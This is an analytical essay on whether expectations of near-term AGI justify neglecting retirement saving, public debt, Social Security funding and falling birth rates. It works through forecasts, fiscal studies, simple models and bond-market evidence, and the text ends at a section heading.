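# Do short AGI timelines make pensions, public debt, fertility and climate policy moot?

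## If you expect AGI soon, should you still plan for a normal future?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Transformative AI is a looser term for AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, whether or not it counts as AGI. People who expect AGI within a few years, or about a decade at most, are said to have short timelines.

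Pension shortfalls, public debt, falling birth rates and climate change do most of their damage over decades, so some people who expect AGI around 2030 find it odd to spend scarce effort now on what a pension fund will owe in 2060. Critics answer that this makes other people's security in old age depend on a forecast. They want plans that still work in a normal future, in which AI matters no more than earlier large technologies did and ordinary long-term plans still make sense. Economists call this hedging, which means giving up something now for protection in case one's main forecast is wrong.

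### How soon is soon?

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, released a scenario called *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). It predicted that the impact of superhuman AI over the next decade would exceed that of the Industrial Revolution. It also noted that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years.

On 10 November 2026 the group brought its own dates sharply forward in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). They all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning roughly that a company would choose its AIs over the best human research team in the world if it could have only one. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028, which would more than meet the definition of AGI above. Their main reason was an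 estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. METR thinks Anthropic is making AI progress at about twice the historical rate, and guesses that AI itself accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

These forecasts move a lot. In the spring, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one forecaster's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported almost no change. But even in the most aggressive version of their August model, the AI-driven acceleration they now infer from METR's report had less than a 4% chance of happening. Progress has also been slower than the group's original scenario predicted. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace,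 a figure they later raised to about 75%.

Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave a more cautious estimate, putting the chance of "powerful AI" by early 2027 at around 6%. That estimate is older than METR's, and early 2027 is a tighter deadline than "some point in 2027", so the two forecasts conflict less than they seem to. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen accepts that very powerful AI is coming but sees a continuum with no discrete point on it. If he's right, there is no particular date after which ordinary plans stop making sense.

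Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, but they call for one in the same post, so anyone who thinks governments or companies might listen has to put more weight on later dates. A median is also the wrong number for planning a pension. Whether AGI comes in 2027 or 2031 makes little difference to a thirty-year-old. She needs to know the chance that it still hasn't come by 2060, and news about the pace of research this autumn affects that chance much less than it affects the median.

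### Solved, dwarfed, or nobody left

People who say that AGI makes a slow problem moot can mean three things. AI might solve the problem, as when fast growth shrinks a debt relative to the economy or robots fill jobs left empty by low birth rates. AI might bring changes so large that the problem persists but matters little by comparison. Or AI might kill everyone, leaving nobody for the problem to affect. An optimist and a pessimist can therefore give the same advice about pensions while expecting opposite outcomes from AI, and a critic who refutes one of them still has to answer the other.

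In *Fertility and the AI event horizon*, the economist Scott Sumner compares rapid AI progress to an event horizon, beyond which no one can forecast any social trend. He sketches three possible futures. In the first, AI progress slows dramatically. In the second, AI stops short of superintelligence, but billions of robots with human-level intelligence do almost all jobs. In the third, superintelligence arrives and takes the world somewhere he cannot imagine. He finds the second "almost insanely optimistic", since everyone could live roughly like a billionaire, though it would disappoint many in Silicon Valley.

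Sumner warns that governments should not base fiscal policy on the expectation of winning a lottery, by which he means getting rich from AI. But he also observes that many AI experts put the odds of winning close to 100%, and that some of the dissenters predict extinction. Neither belief, he writes, "leaves much room to worry about the public debt". He is right that experts who hold either belief should worry little about the debt. His warning still applies to anyone less certain, including Sumner himself, who leans towards thinking that superintelligence may not be possible in the near or even medium term.

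The same reasoning turned up in an online discussion of ageing societies. One participant described a view common among rationalists, a community with a long-standing interest in AI risk, that climate change would be a top priority if technology weren't likely either to reduce the harm or to create much bigger problems. The participant asked whether ageing populations belonged in the same category. Someone replied that this attitude deserved a name, "technocrastinating", and that technology has been progressing for a while, so at some point people must stop waiting for it and act. The criticism is fair when applied to a general faith in progress, which sets no date by which it can be tested. It is weaker against someone who names a year, because others can check the forecast when that year arrives, but it applies again if the person then postpones the date and keeps waiting.

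### Retirement saving

People who expect AGI soon still have to decide whether to save for retirement. The bluntest advice came from Elon Musk, who told a podcast in January 2026, "Don't worry about squirreling money away for retirement in 10 or 20 years," and added, "It won't matter" (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*). Musk expects AI to surpass the combined intelligence of all humans by 2030, and he expects AI and robots to produce enough for everybody to have whatever they want. He admits he is more optimistic than most. His audience has less room for error than he does. In a Federal Reserve survey that Quiroz-Gutierrez cites, only 55% of American adults had set aside enough to cover three months of expenses.

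In a Bloomberg column reprinted by Advisor Perspectives, Allison Schrager replied to Musk that railways, the telegraph and electricity transformed American life, yet growth averaged just under 2% a year between 1850 and 1929. If AI resembles them, she expects markets to rise, though probably not enough to make up for how little Americans save. If AI is exceptional and cures cancer, people will live longer and need money for more years, and the wages of human carers will probably go up. If it disappoints, the data centres won't pay off and share prices will stay down for years. She accepts Musk's conclusion only if AI kills everyone, and she refuses to plan around that.

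Her reply is strong for the futures she describes, but Musk's isn't among them. In her most favourable case human carers are still scarce and expensive, whereas he assumes robots that can do the caring and almost everything else. Both can be right, because she is telling people to save in case AGI doesn't come, or comes in a weaker form than he expects, while he is describing life if it does come and goes well.

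Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting pathogens, accepts something close to Musk's timing but still saves for retirement. In *Personal AI Planning*, Kaufman (2024) thought serious changes were possible within two to five years and took that into account at work. At home he kept saving, booking dance gigs a year ahead and raising his children for roughly the world of the recent past. He thinks most futures with extremely capable AI would be either very good or very bad, and if everyone ends up rich or dead, his savings won't have changed much. His personal choices matter most in worlds where AI is "not that big a deal", so he plans for those.

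That settles which future retirement savings are for, but not how much to save. You can enjoy money you spend today whatever AI does later, so spending looks better relative to saving as a normal future becomes less likely. Kaufman makes some adjustments for this himself. He is warier of tying money up, and suspects that his solar panels may have been a mistake for that reason.

A rule of thumb that circulates among effective altruists is to scale your saving by your estimate of the chance that transformative AI will not arrive before you retire. If you put that chance at 30%, you save 30% of what you would otherwise have saved.

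A simple model shows how good the rule is. Suppose someone saves a share *s* of her income and spends the rest, each doubling of spending adds the same amount to her wellbeing (log utility), and retirement counts one third as much as working life. In a normal future, she maximises ln(1 − *s*) + ⅓ ln(*s*) by saving 25%. Now suppose *p* is the chance that transformative AI doesn't arrive before she retires, and that her savings are worthless if it does. The weight on retirement falls from ⅓ to *p*/3, and the best saving rate becomes (*p*/3) ÷ (1 + *p*/3).

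| Chance of no transformative AI before retirement | Saving rate under the rule | Best saving rate in the model |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25% | 25% |
| 80% | 20% | 21% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 14% |
| 30% | 7.5% | 9% |
| 10% | 2.5% | 3% |

These numbers are illustrative and depend on the assumptions, but the direction is instructive. At a 30% chance she should save about 9% of her income, which is 36% of the normal amount, slightly more than the 30% the rule gives. The rule is a little low because a person who cuts her saving spends more now, and each extra dollar spent now does less for her than the one before. It is still a decent approximation, and it implies saving much more than Musk's zero.

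The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz would save more than that. In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023), he thinks it very likely that AGI, if it comes reasonably soon, wipes out everything of value, but he still tells readers to save most of what they would in a normal world. He recalls that staff at the RAND Corporation, who planned American nuclear strategy, paid nothing into their retirement accounts because they didn't expect to live long enough to need them. Given how close some Cold War crises came to nuclear war, he doesn't find that crazy, but he thinks it was the wrong way to react to such a risk. He argues that living as though there is no tomorrow is fun for a week or a month, but then people come to dread the future they haven't prepared for. Money also buys influence over events, including those on the way to AGI.

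The RAND staff have a decent defence, though, because they can reverse the decision to stop. Someone who pauses contributions for five years will know far more about AI by then, and a well-paid professional can start again. But many people would discover their mistake at a bad time. In Schrager's disappointing scenario, the market has just fallen and stays down. A saver who works in or near AI could lose her job in the same month that she learns she needs a pension after all.

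Mowshowitz is even firmer that people shouldn't borrow heavily now on the assumption that money will soon be worthless. He asks what the borrower plans to do if the loan falls due in 2033 and the world is still there. Anyone who intends to repay has to keep the money available, and so has gained very little. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's post about *AI 2027* tested believers in a similar way, offering to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines. He conceded that the bet can't work for people who regard doom or utopia as certain soon after AGI, and called that a "super extreme view".

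Retirement accounts in the United States mostly don't lock money away until old age, though the belief that they do explains part of the reluctance to save. Mowshowitz says emptying one early means losing 10% of the funds, paying the tax due and waiting about a week, and after enough years the tax advantages outweigh the penalty. The type of account matters more than usual for someone with short timelines. Savers pay into a Roth account from taxed income, and they can withdraw those contributions without further tax once the money is in a Roth IRA. But if they withdraw the gains before the age of 59½, a top-rate taxpayer can owe 37% income tax on them plus the 10% penalty, compared with a top federal rate of 23.8% on long-term gains in an ordinary investment account. Savers who use a pre-tax account get a deduction at the start. They can later convert the money to a Roth IRA, pay the tax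 and withdraw the converted sum five years on without a penalty. Pre-tax is usually the safer choice for a person who thinks she may want the money at 45.

### Would savings really be worthless after AGI?

Everything in the table assumes so, but Rudolf Laine, writing as L Rudolf L (2024), argues nearly the reverse in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*. He says money is currently surprisingly bad at buying results, because talented people are hard to identify and often don't want to work for whoever is paying. In his account, AI removes both obstacles, because anyone with enough computing power can run copies of the best AI researcher, and the copies will do dull work without complaint. Money then buys more than ever, while most people lose the one thing they had to sell, their labour. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a response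 to Laine, adds that if everyone has equally good AI investment advice, everyone earns the same return, and the shares of wealth people held before AGI stay fixed.

Many readers took this as personal advice to save more. Laine has since written that he isn't really interested in whether someone should save for AGI. His concern is that states look after their people partly because they need them as workers, and that AGI would remove that reason. He doesn't expect material want in the richest scenarios. He calculates that if American billionaires gave 1% of their wealth to foreigners, their fortunes would have to double sixteen times for the gift to reach $500,000 for every person on Earth, which wouldn't take long in an economy that doubles every few months. Commenters under his essay argued that with abundance on that scale, a tiny amount of savings would be enough to live on, and that owning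 a whole planet is hardly better than owning half of one. Small owners might also lose what they have. The LessWrong post *How much of their original capital did the French nobility retain* compares this risk to the Revolution, when the nobles lost their capital by force, and imagines a subtler version in which laws and finance grow so complex that people lose it by due process.

In the model above, which uses log utility, even a thousandfold return doesn't by itself change the share of income the saver should save. That share does depend on the chance that, after AGI, she has no wage or adequate public income but still has her property rights. If this happens in a third of the futures with AGI, and savings are then as useful as in a normal retirement, the saver with a 30% chance of no transformative AI should save about 15% of her income instead of 9%. Moderate worry about Laine's scenario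 therefore changes the best saving rate more than any of the recent changes in AGI forecasts do.

### From savers to governments

The same logic extends to public policy. A measure is worth its cost if

(chance of a normal future × benefit there) + (chance of AGI × benefit there) > cost.

Suppose a government believes there is an 80% chance of AGI before a measure pays off. The measure costs $10 billion and would bring benefits of $80 billion in a normal future, but nothing after AGI. Its expected benefit is 0.2 × $80 billion, or $16 billion, so the government should go ahead even though it thinks the money will probably be wasted. If the benefit in a normal future were $40 billion, the expected benefit would be only $8 billion and the measure would not be worth funding, even though it would return four dollars for every dollar spent in a normal future. To break even, a measure must return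 five times its cost in a normal future if the chance of AGI is 80%, twenty times if it is 95%, and a hundred times if it is 99%, which is roughly how certain Sumner's experts are when they stop worrying about debt.

So short timelines make slow policies much harder to justify, but don't rule them out. The case for these policies is stronger if some of the benefit arrives before AGI or survives it. In the $40 billion case, a benefit of $5 billion after AGI raises the expected benefit by $4 billion, to $12 billion. Laine's argument suggests that public pensions might provide such a benefit. If people lose their bargaining power along with their jobs, a pension they already have a legal claim to could be worth more than a promise no one has made yet.

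People with short timelines can fairly reply that passing this test isn't enough, because ministers have limited time and voters have limited patience. If spending $10 billion on AI safety would bring an expected $30 billion in benefits, spending it on a pension reform worth $16 billion is a mistake. The hedge may also lock up money or be impossible to undo, when a cheaper measure would keep the same options open. And since some forecasts put AGI as early as 2027, a government could learn a great deal by waiting two years before making an expensive commitment. These objections are strongest against costly measures that lose little by delay. They are weaker against routine upkeep, because the actuaries who would fix a pension formula wouldn't otherwise work on AI safety.

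A government is also in a different position from a saver. If Kaufman misjudges AI, he and his family bear most of the cost, and he can change his contributions next month. A finance ministry acts for millions of people who don't share its forecast and can't opt out of it, and workers need years of notice before a pension age changes. However, a state has less need of a reserve because it can borrow in a crisis and tax AI profits later, which no household can do. But its revenues already rise and fall with AI. Schrager notes that fast growth would bring in more tax and make the debt easier to pay, while if AI disappoints, the government would collect less and owe just as much. A treasury that puts off hard choices because it expects AGI therefore increases its existing financial exposure to AI.

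## Would AI-driven growth pay off public debt and fund state pensions?

Elon Musk predicts that the United States will go bankrupt without AI and robots. "Nothing else will solve the national debt," he said in remarks reported by Fortune (2026). Congress could also raise taxes or cut spending, but it has shown little willingness to do either, so much depends on whether growth could solve the debt problem.

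Economists usually measure the burden by the debt ratio, which is government debt held by the public as a percentage of annual GDP. Each year it changes by roughly

(interest rate − growth rate) × debt ratio + primary deficit,

where the primary deficit is the government's overspending before it pays any interest, as a share of GDP. Suppose debt is 100% of GDP, the interest rate and the growth rate are both 4%, and the primary deficit is 3%. The debt ratio then rises by 3 points a year. If growth goes up to 5% and nothing else changes, it still rises by 2 points a year. Growth can also shrink the primary deficit, by bringing in more tax or by outrunning spending, and in the projections below this matters more than the gap between growth and interest.

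Economic growth eases the debt burden only if it raises GDP in dollars, because the Treasury owes dollars. This is a problem for Musk's claim that AI-driven growth can solve the debt problem, since he also expects AI to bring "significant deflation", according to Fortune (2025). If output rises 20% in a year while prices fall 15%, GDP in dollars rises only 2%, which barely lowers the debt ratio. Musk's solution therefore works only if the Federal Reserve can stop prices from falling that fast.

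### What an extra half point of growth buys

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) expects US public debt to rise from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% in 2056. Its projection already assumes that AI will add 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity (TFP) growth over the next decade. TFP growth is the growth in output that increases in labour and capital do not explain, and it is the usual measure of technical progress. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) estimated what a larger boost would do if Congress left its policies unchanged.

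| Extra TFP growth per year | Who gets the extra income | Debt ratio after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| None (CBO baseline) | – | 175% |
| 0.5 points | Everyone, in proportion to income | 136% |
| 0.5 points | The richest fifth, from work and capital | 126% |
| 1 point | The richest fifth, from capital only | 126% |
| 1 point | The richest fifth, from work and capital | 81% |

The extra half point makes GDP 16% larger after 30 years and lowers the final debt ratio by 39 points, about half of the projected rise. Of those 39 points, 2 come from higher revenue relative to GDP, 7 from the combined effect of faster growth and higher interest rates on existing debt, and 30 from spending that grows more slowly than the economy. Pensions already being paid rise with prices, so they fall behind GDP. The discretionary spending that Congress votes on each year also falls behind, dropping from 6.1% of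 GDP in 2025 to 4.5% in 2056.

Dynan and colleagues warn that the improvement may be "at least partly illusory", because Congress has rarely let this happen. Neither revenue nor non-defence discretionary spending has shown a trend relative to GDP for six decades. As a country gets richer, voters tend to want better roads and hospitals, and the wages of the workers who build and staff them rise too. If all spending apart from interest kept pace with GDP, only about 9 of the 39 points would remain, and the debt ratio would still reach 166%. That is probably too pessimistic, since the law makes pensions lag behind GDP, but much of the gain still depends on restraint that Congress could exercise without AI.

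In the table, doubling the boost to TFP does nothing for the debt if the extra income goes to owners of capital, but lowers it by 94 points if the richest fifth earn it from work as well. This is because the richest fifth pay an average of 25.9% of their income in federal tax, whereas Dynan and colleagues put the rate on AI-driven capital income at about 15%. The tax code treats new equipment very lightly, investors can put off tax on their gains until they sell, and heirs can escape much of it. More inequality reduces the debt in the half-point scenarios because the richest fifth pay a higher rate than the average household, which pays only 20.6%.

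In the 94-point case, the other four-fifths of Americans get none of the extra income. Simply doubling the 39-point result suggests that if everyone shared in a full point of growth, the debt ratio would end up near today's level.

### Bigger booms, and what eats them

Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026), in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, model a once-in-a-generation productivity boom over ten years. By itself, the boom would cut the annual deficit from roughly 6% of GDP to 2%. They then subtract the effects of five changes that an AI boom in particular might bring: longer lives, which mean more years of pension payments; income support for displaced workers; a shift in income from labour to lightly taxed capital; higher interest rates; and more defence spending because of an AI arms race. Together these could reverse more than half of the improvement, leaving a deficit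 above 4%. The arms race and longer lives are the most speculative of the five, at least within ten years. The shift towards capital is harder to dismiss, and the Budget Lab at Yale found that it matters a great deal.

In the lab's July study, John Iselin and Ryan Nunn estimate that rapid AI growth would raise federal revenue by up to $216 billion in 2030. According to the extracts in TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026), the gain would be about twice as large if labour kept its 2026 share of income. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) notes that the CBO expects a deficit of $2.2 trillion that year. The extra revenue would therefore cover at most about a tenth of the deficit, or about a fifth if labour kept its share.

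An earlier Yale study looked at spending on people who lose their jobs, assuming that productivity grows 2.5% a year for five years, up from 1.8% over the past decade. According to Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026), the debt ratio in 2035 would then be about 100% with full employment, against 118% without the boom. If many people leave the workforce and get $5,500 a year each, it would be 108%. If they get $42,000, about the average value of retirement benefits, it would be 112%. Job losses and generous support would together cancel about 12 of the 18 points of improvement, but only 4 of those 12 come from the larger payments.

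ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, doesn't expect labour to lose out. It points out that labour's share of US income stayed mostly between 57% and 64% from the 1950s to 2023, despite enormous technological change, because displaced workers moved into new occupations. This is a good reason to doubt that labour's share will collapse if AI resembles earlier technologies, but a much weaker one if AGI arrives, since AGI could also do most of the new office jobs. Congress could also tax capital more heavily, which would undo much of the damage projected in all these studies, though ITIF warns that higher taxes would discourage investment.

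### Why pensions depend on wages

State pensions are more exposed to a falling labour share than the budget as a whole. In the United States, workers and employers together pay 12.4% of earnings, up to $184,500 a year, into Social Security's retirement and disability funds. These payroll taxes provided about 91% of the retirement fund's income in 2025, according to the Social Security Administration's *Status of the Social Security and Medicare Programs* (2026). The fund has been drawing down its reserves since 2021, partly because the population is ageing, and its trustees expect them to run out in the fourth quarter of 2032. After that, its income would cover 78% of promised benefits. If Congress changed the law to combine the retirement and disability funds, their reserves would last until the third quarter of 2034, after which their income would cover 83% of benefits.

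Faster growth helps Social Security because pensions rise only with prices once they begin. A new retiree's first pension reflects the general rise in wages over her career. Suppose it starts at 40% of the average wage. If real wages grow by 1.14% a year, the trustees' long-run assumption, her pension will be worth about 32% of the average wage twenty years later. If AI adds a percentage point to wage growth, it will be worth about 26%. She can buy the same amount in both cases, but with faster growth each worker's payroll tax covers more of the cost. The program saves money because older pensioners fall further behind everyone else, and they may use their votes to oppose that.

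All of this requires wages to rise. The Social Security Administration's *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* puts labour compensation at 58.0% of GDP in 2025, below its 1969–2019 average of 62.1%, and assumes that it will recover to 61.2% by 2035. If AI instead cut the share from 58% to 48%, GDP would have to be 21% larger to keep total labour income the same. Lower wages would eventually reduce pensions, but only for people who haven't retired yet, so the fund would lose income long before it saved anything.

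In the capital-only scenario from the table, GDP is 35% larger after 30 years, but wages are no higher than they would have been without AI, and there are 6% fewer workers. So payroll tax receipts would probably fall despite the growth. Inequality among workers also reduces receipts, because pay above $184,500 is exempt from the tax. A change can therefore improve the Treasury's overall finances while leaving the pension fund worse off.

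Even if labour keeps its share of income, moderately faster growth would only delay the depletion of the Social Security trust funds. In the trustees' optimistic scenario, productivity grows by 1.93% a year instead of 1.63% and demographics are more favourable, but the combined funds still run out in 2048. In 95% of the Social Security Administration's 5,000 simulations, they run out between 2032 and 2039. Those simulations are based on past variation, so they are of limited use for predicting the effects of AGI.

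Social Security's 75-year shortfall is 4.42% of taxable payroll. CRFB's *Analysis of the 2026 Social Security Trustees' Report* (2026) puts this at 1.5% of GDP, which a much richer country could easily afford. But if the new income goes to capital rather than wages, Congress would have to pass a law to move some of it into the fund. The retirement fund is due to run out only five years after the AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher, so tax receipts from a boom would have to arrive very quickly to delay this.

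### What lenders seem to expect

If AGI is close, the bond market should already show it. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish set out the argument in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. It concerns the real interest rate, which is the interest rate after inflation is subtracted, and in simplified form it says that

real interest rate ≈ impatience + (aversion to uneven consumption × growth) + yearly extinction risk.

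People who expect AGI to make them much richer in ten years want to spend some of that money now, so they borrow more and save less. People who expect AGI to kill them also see little point in saving. Both expectations make lenders scarce, so both should raise interest rates.

Suppose impatience is 1% a year and the aversion to uneven consumption is 1. The real interest rate should then be 3% with growth of 2%, and 31% with growth of 30%. With 2% growth and a 5% risk of extinction each year, it should be 8%. At the end of 2025, 30-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded roughly 2.5%. Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded in March, discusses why Silicon Valley's growth expectations weren't yet showing up in interest rates. Chow and colleagues see two possible explanations: AGI is further away than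 its forecasters think, or the market is badly wrong.

A third possibility is that investors take AGI seriously but aren't confident about it. Suppose they expect 2% growth for ten years, then some chance that AGI raises it to 30% for the next twenty. With the same impatience and aversion as before, the 30-year real yield would be 3.0% if they gave AGI no chance, about 3.4% at a 10% chance, 5.3% at 50% and 8.3% at 80%. A 10% chance raises the yield so little because investors value a safe bond mainly for the futures in which they aren't already rich, just as Kaufman saves for worlds where AI is no big deal. Low yields are therefore decent evidence that the typical investor doesn't share the AI Futures Project's confidence, but poor evidence that investors have ruled AGI out.

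Someone with short timelines can reply that the market is wrong. Traders had no special insight into AI in 2022, and a person who foresees AGI can't easily correct the price of US government debt. She could bet on higher interest rates, but she would profit only if other investors came to agree with her before AGI made the winnings pointless. The reply is fair, but it requires her to think she knows better than the people with the most money at stake.

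Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) also objects to the theory itself, arguing that economic growth "is not really one thing". The formula works well if growth means more of the same goods, because a tenth car is worth less than the first. But growth can also bring new goods. If a drug that adds twenty healthy years goes on sale in 2045, a dollar might be worth more to you then than now, even though you will be richer. In that case you would save for the drug, and interest rates could stay flat or fall.

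Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, predicts a large rise in interest rates. In the model, labour income shifts to AI, and each household's share of the AI workforce depends on its wealth when the technology arrives. Households therefore race to build up wealth beforehand, which pushes one-year interest rates to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without the race. Actual rates have not risen anywhere near that much. Either people don't expect such a race or they aren't acting on that expectation, and the model can't be used to determine which.

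The best direct evidence points the other way. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (first circulated as *Pricing Transformative AI*), Andrews and Farboodi (2025) tracked US government bond yields around 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around the 17 releases after which forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction site, expected AGI sooner. Yields didn't change significantly around the other 13. Dropping any single release doesn't overturn the result, but dropping two or three can make it statistically insignificant.

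Under the standard theory, each release would have lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or made extinction or a post-scarcity economy seem less likely. Neither is a natural reaction to good news about AI, so Andrews and Farboodi look for other explanations. AI might enrich shareholders while the people who buy safe bonds expect to consume less. A later model by Maresca produces falling rates in this way. The rich might also save most of their gains, partly in government bonds. Or investors might think that AI makes US debt safer, although the price of insurance against a US default showed no clear pattern.

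So investors do seem to react to AI. But if good news about AI lowers yields, low yields can't be strong evidence that AGI is far away. Chow and colleagues' argument depends on rates moving in the direction their formula predicts, and so far they haven't.

### The cost of refinancing

Higher interest rates make it harder for a government to grow out of its debt, because it has to keep replacing old bonds with new ones at the higher rates. The CBO assumes that rates rise by roughly as much as TFP growth does. If rates didn't rise at all, Dynan and colleagues' half-point scenario would leave the debt ratio another 12 points lower.

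Interest costs could rise before tax revenue does, because lenders can raise rates as soon as they expect a boom, while tax receipts rise only once it arrives. With debt at about 100% of GDP, each extra percentage point of interest eventually costs about 1% of GDP a year. If rates rose from 3% to 10%, the low end of Maresca's range, the extra cost would be about 7% of GDP a year once the government had refinanced all its debt, which is more than today's deficit. Long-dated bonds would delay this increase, and the falls in rates that Andrews and Farboodi found have so far made borrowing slightly cheaper. But a treasury that expects AGI has a good reason to borrow long-term at today's rates.

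### If growth really reached 30%

None of the fiscal studies models the world that Musk or the AI Futures Project describes. Dynan and colleagues' highest-growth scenario adds one percentage point a year to total factor productivity growth, which makes the economy 35% larger after three decades than it would otherwise be. An economy growing at 30% a year would expand by 35% in about 14 months.

Rough arithmetic suggests that Musk could be right about such a world. Suppose the government collects 17% of GDP in tax and spends 20% before interest, roughly as the United States does. After three years of 30% annual growth, GDP would be 2.2 times as large. If spending had risen only with prices, it would be 9% of GDP, leaving a primary surplus of about 8%. Existing fixed-rate bonds, before interest, would have shrunk by more than half relative to the economy. Even if tax revenue fell by half as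 a share of GDP, the primary budget would be close to balance.

Growth wouldn't do much about newly issued debt, though. If Chow and colleagues' formula holds, the government pays 31% on new bonds while the economy grows 30%, so refinanced debt doesn't shrink relative to GDP. The relief would come from old bonds and from spending that grows more slowly than the economy, but it would be hard to hold spending down if millions of people had lost their jobs. Tax revenue could also fall by much more than half. A public finance framework published by Brookings describes a hypothetical stage at which AI systems run AI companies themselves and reinvest most of the surplus, leaving little profit that the current tax system could tax.

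So the fiscal studies don't show that Musk is wrong, and their debt ratios for 2056 are useless if AGI arrives in 2030. Their finding about taxes would still apply, and would matter more the faster labour's share of income fell. AGI forecasts give no reason to expect Congress to tax capital more or hold spending down. They also don't help a government that gets only the half point of extra growth and still has to fund pensions in 2032.

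## Does AGI make falling birth rates irrelevant?

The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have over her life at current birth rates. Without migration, a population stays the same size at a rate of about 2.1, called the replacement rate. Worldwide, the replacement rate is nearer 2.2, because more people in poor countries die young.

World fertility is 2.3 births per woman, down from 3.3 in 1990, according to UN figures in IISD's *Global population to peak this century*. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think it has since fallen below replacement for the first time in human history. They expect the population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056 (Aris 2026, *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*), while the UN (2024) expects it to peak at 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

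Recent birth data support the lower projection. Across 37 countries with new data, births were 9.3% below the UN's projections. The UN's *World Population Prospects 2024* gave an 80% chance that the world's population will peak this century, up from about 30% a decade earlier. South Korea's fertility rate is around 0.8 and Singapore's is 0.87. Fernández-Villaverde told Derek Thompson in *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think* that the American rate is 1.57, and that the world's population is still growing because the large generations born in the 1950s and 1960s are still alive.

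Economists worry that falling birth rates will mean more retirees for each worker to support and fewer people to come up with new ideas. The first effect has already begun, while the second would take most of a century to do serious damage, so the date of AGI matters differently for each.

### Too few workers, or too few jobs?

In 2022 Scott Alexander, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, argued on his blog Astral Codex Ten that people "really have to choose" between fearing a labour shortage and fearing mass technological unemployment. He was more worried about unemployment. If workers did become scarce, he expected their pay to rise and firms to look harder for ways to save labour.

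Some of his population figures are now out of date, though this doesn't affect his point about labour. He had China's population falling to 800 million by 2100 and India's to 1.6 billion. The UN now projects 633 million for China, according to AP's *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion to a peak* (2024). For India, ThePrint's *India’s population to peak at 1.7 billion, in next 35 years* reports a 12% fall from the peak, which would leave about 1.5 billion.

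He is right about any single year, if workers can move freely between jobs. But a country could run short of workers in the 2030s and of jobs in the 2040s. It could also have both shortages at once, if AI replaces accountants years before a robot can safely lift a frail man out of the bath. And a pension fund that depends on payroll taxes loses revenue whether workers were never born or lost their jobs to machines.

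Some evidence suggests that firms adapt as Alexander expects. Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2026), in *Baby Busts and Growth Booms*, studied seven decades of falling birth rates. Countries with one fewer birth a year per 100 people had about 22% higher GDP per working-age adult forty years later, according to a summary from MIT. That difference in births is about half of the worldwide fall since 1950. Acemoglu and colleagues think firms short of young workers invest in labour-saving technology. They checked this against deaths in the Second World War. Military deaths, which were mostly of young men, were associated with higher GDP per person later, and civilian deaths with lower.

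The economics blogger Noah Smith isn't convinced by the study. The cross-country result loses statistical significance once the researchers control for factors such as education and urbanisation. They also found no effect on total GDP, but their estimates are too imprecise to rule out a harmful one. Smith quotes Fernández-Villaverde's objection that nothing in the data resembles today's lowest birth rates. A country with a fertility rate of 1.56 keeps about 40% of its population after a century, while one at 0.75 keeps about 3.5%. The study is reasonable evidence that ordinary automation can compensate for gradual ageing, but it provides little evidence about whether it can do so in South Korea.

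### Fewer people, fewer ideas

Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, worked out what happens in standard models of economic growth when the population shrinks. In the simplest version everyone has some chance of discovering something useful, so

growth rate of knowledge = constant × population.

A stable population then produces steady growth for ever. If the population falls by 1% a year, the growth rate falls by 1% a year as well, and all the growth still to come adds up to a finite amount. Income per person ends up at

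today's income × e^(*g*/*η*),

where *g* is the current growth rate of income per person and *η* is the rate at which the population declines. If both are 1%, people end up about 2.7 times as rich as they are now, and stay at that level while their numbers dwindle towards zero. Jones calls this the Empty Planet result. If ideas also get harder to find, as recent research suggests, final income is only 60–90% higher than today's.

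Nobody in the model gets poorer, but Jones assumes that knowledge is never lost. Some people who worry about falling birth rates doubt this, because much of the knowledge that keeps an industrial economy running exists only in workers' heads. Jones mentions one precedent, Tasmania, whose small population lost technology over thousands of years. But the economist who drew attention to that case thought such losses mattered little for the world as a whole.

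How far AI changes this depends on whether it helps researchers or replaces them. If AI helps each person produce twice as many ideas, final income in the simplest version of the model rises from 2.7 to 7.4 times today's, but growth still stops because it depends on a shrinking number of people. In the version where ideas get harder to find, the doubling raises the final income gain from 60–90% to roughly 90–140%. If AI systems instead do research on their own and produce as many ideas as half of today's population, growth in the simplest version never falls below half its current rate, however few people are left.

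### Hanson's deadline

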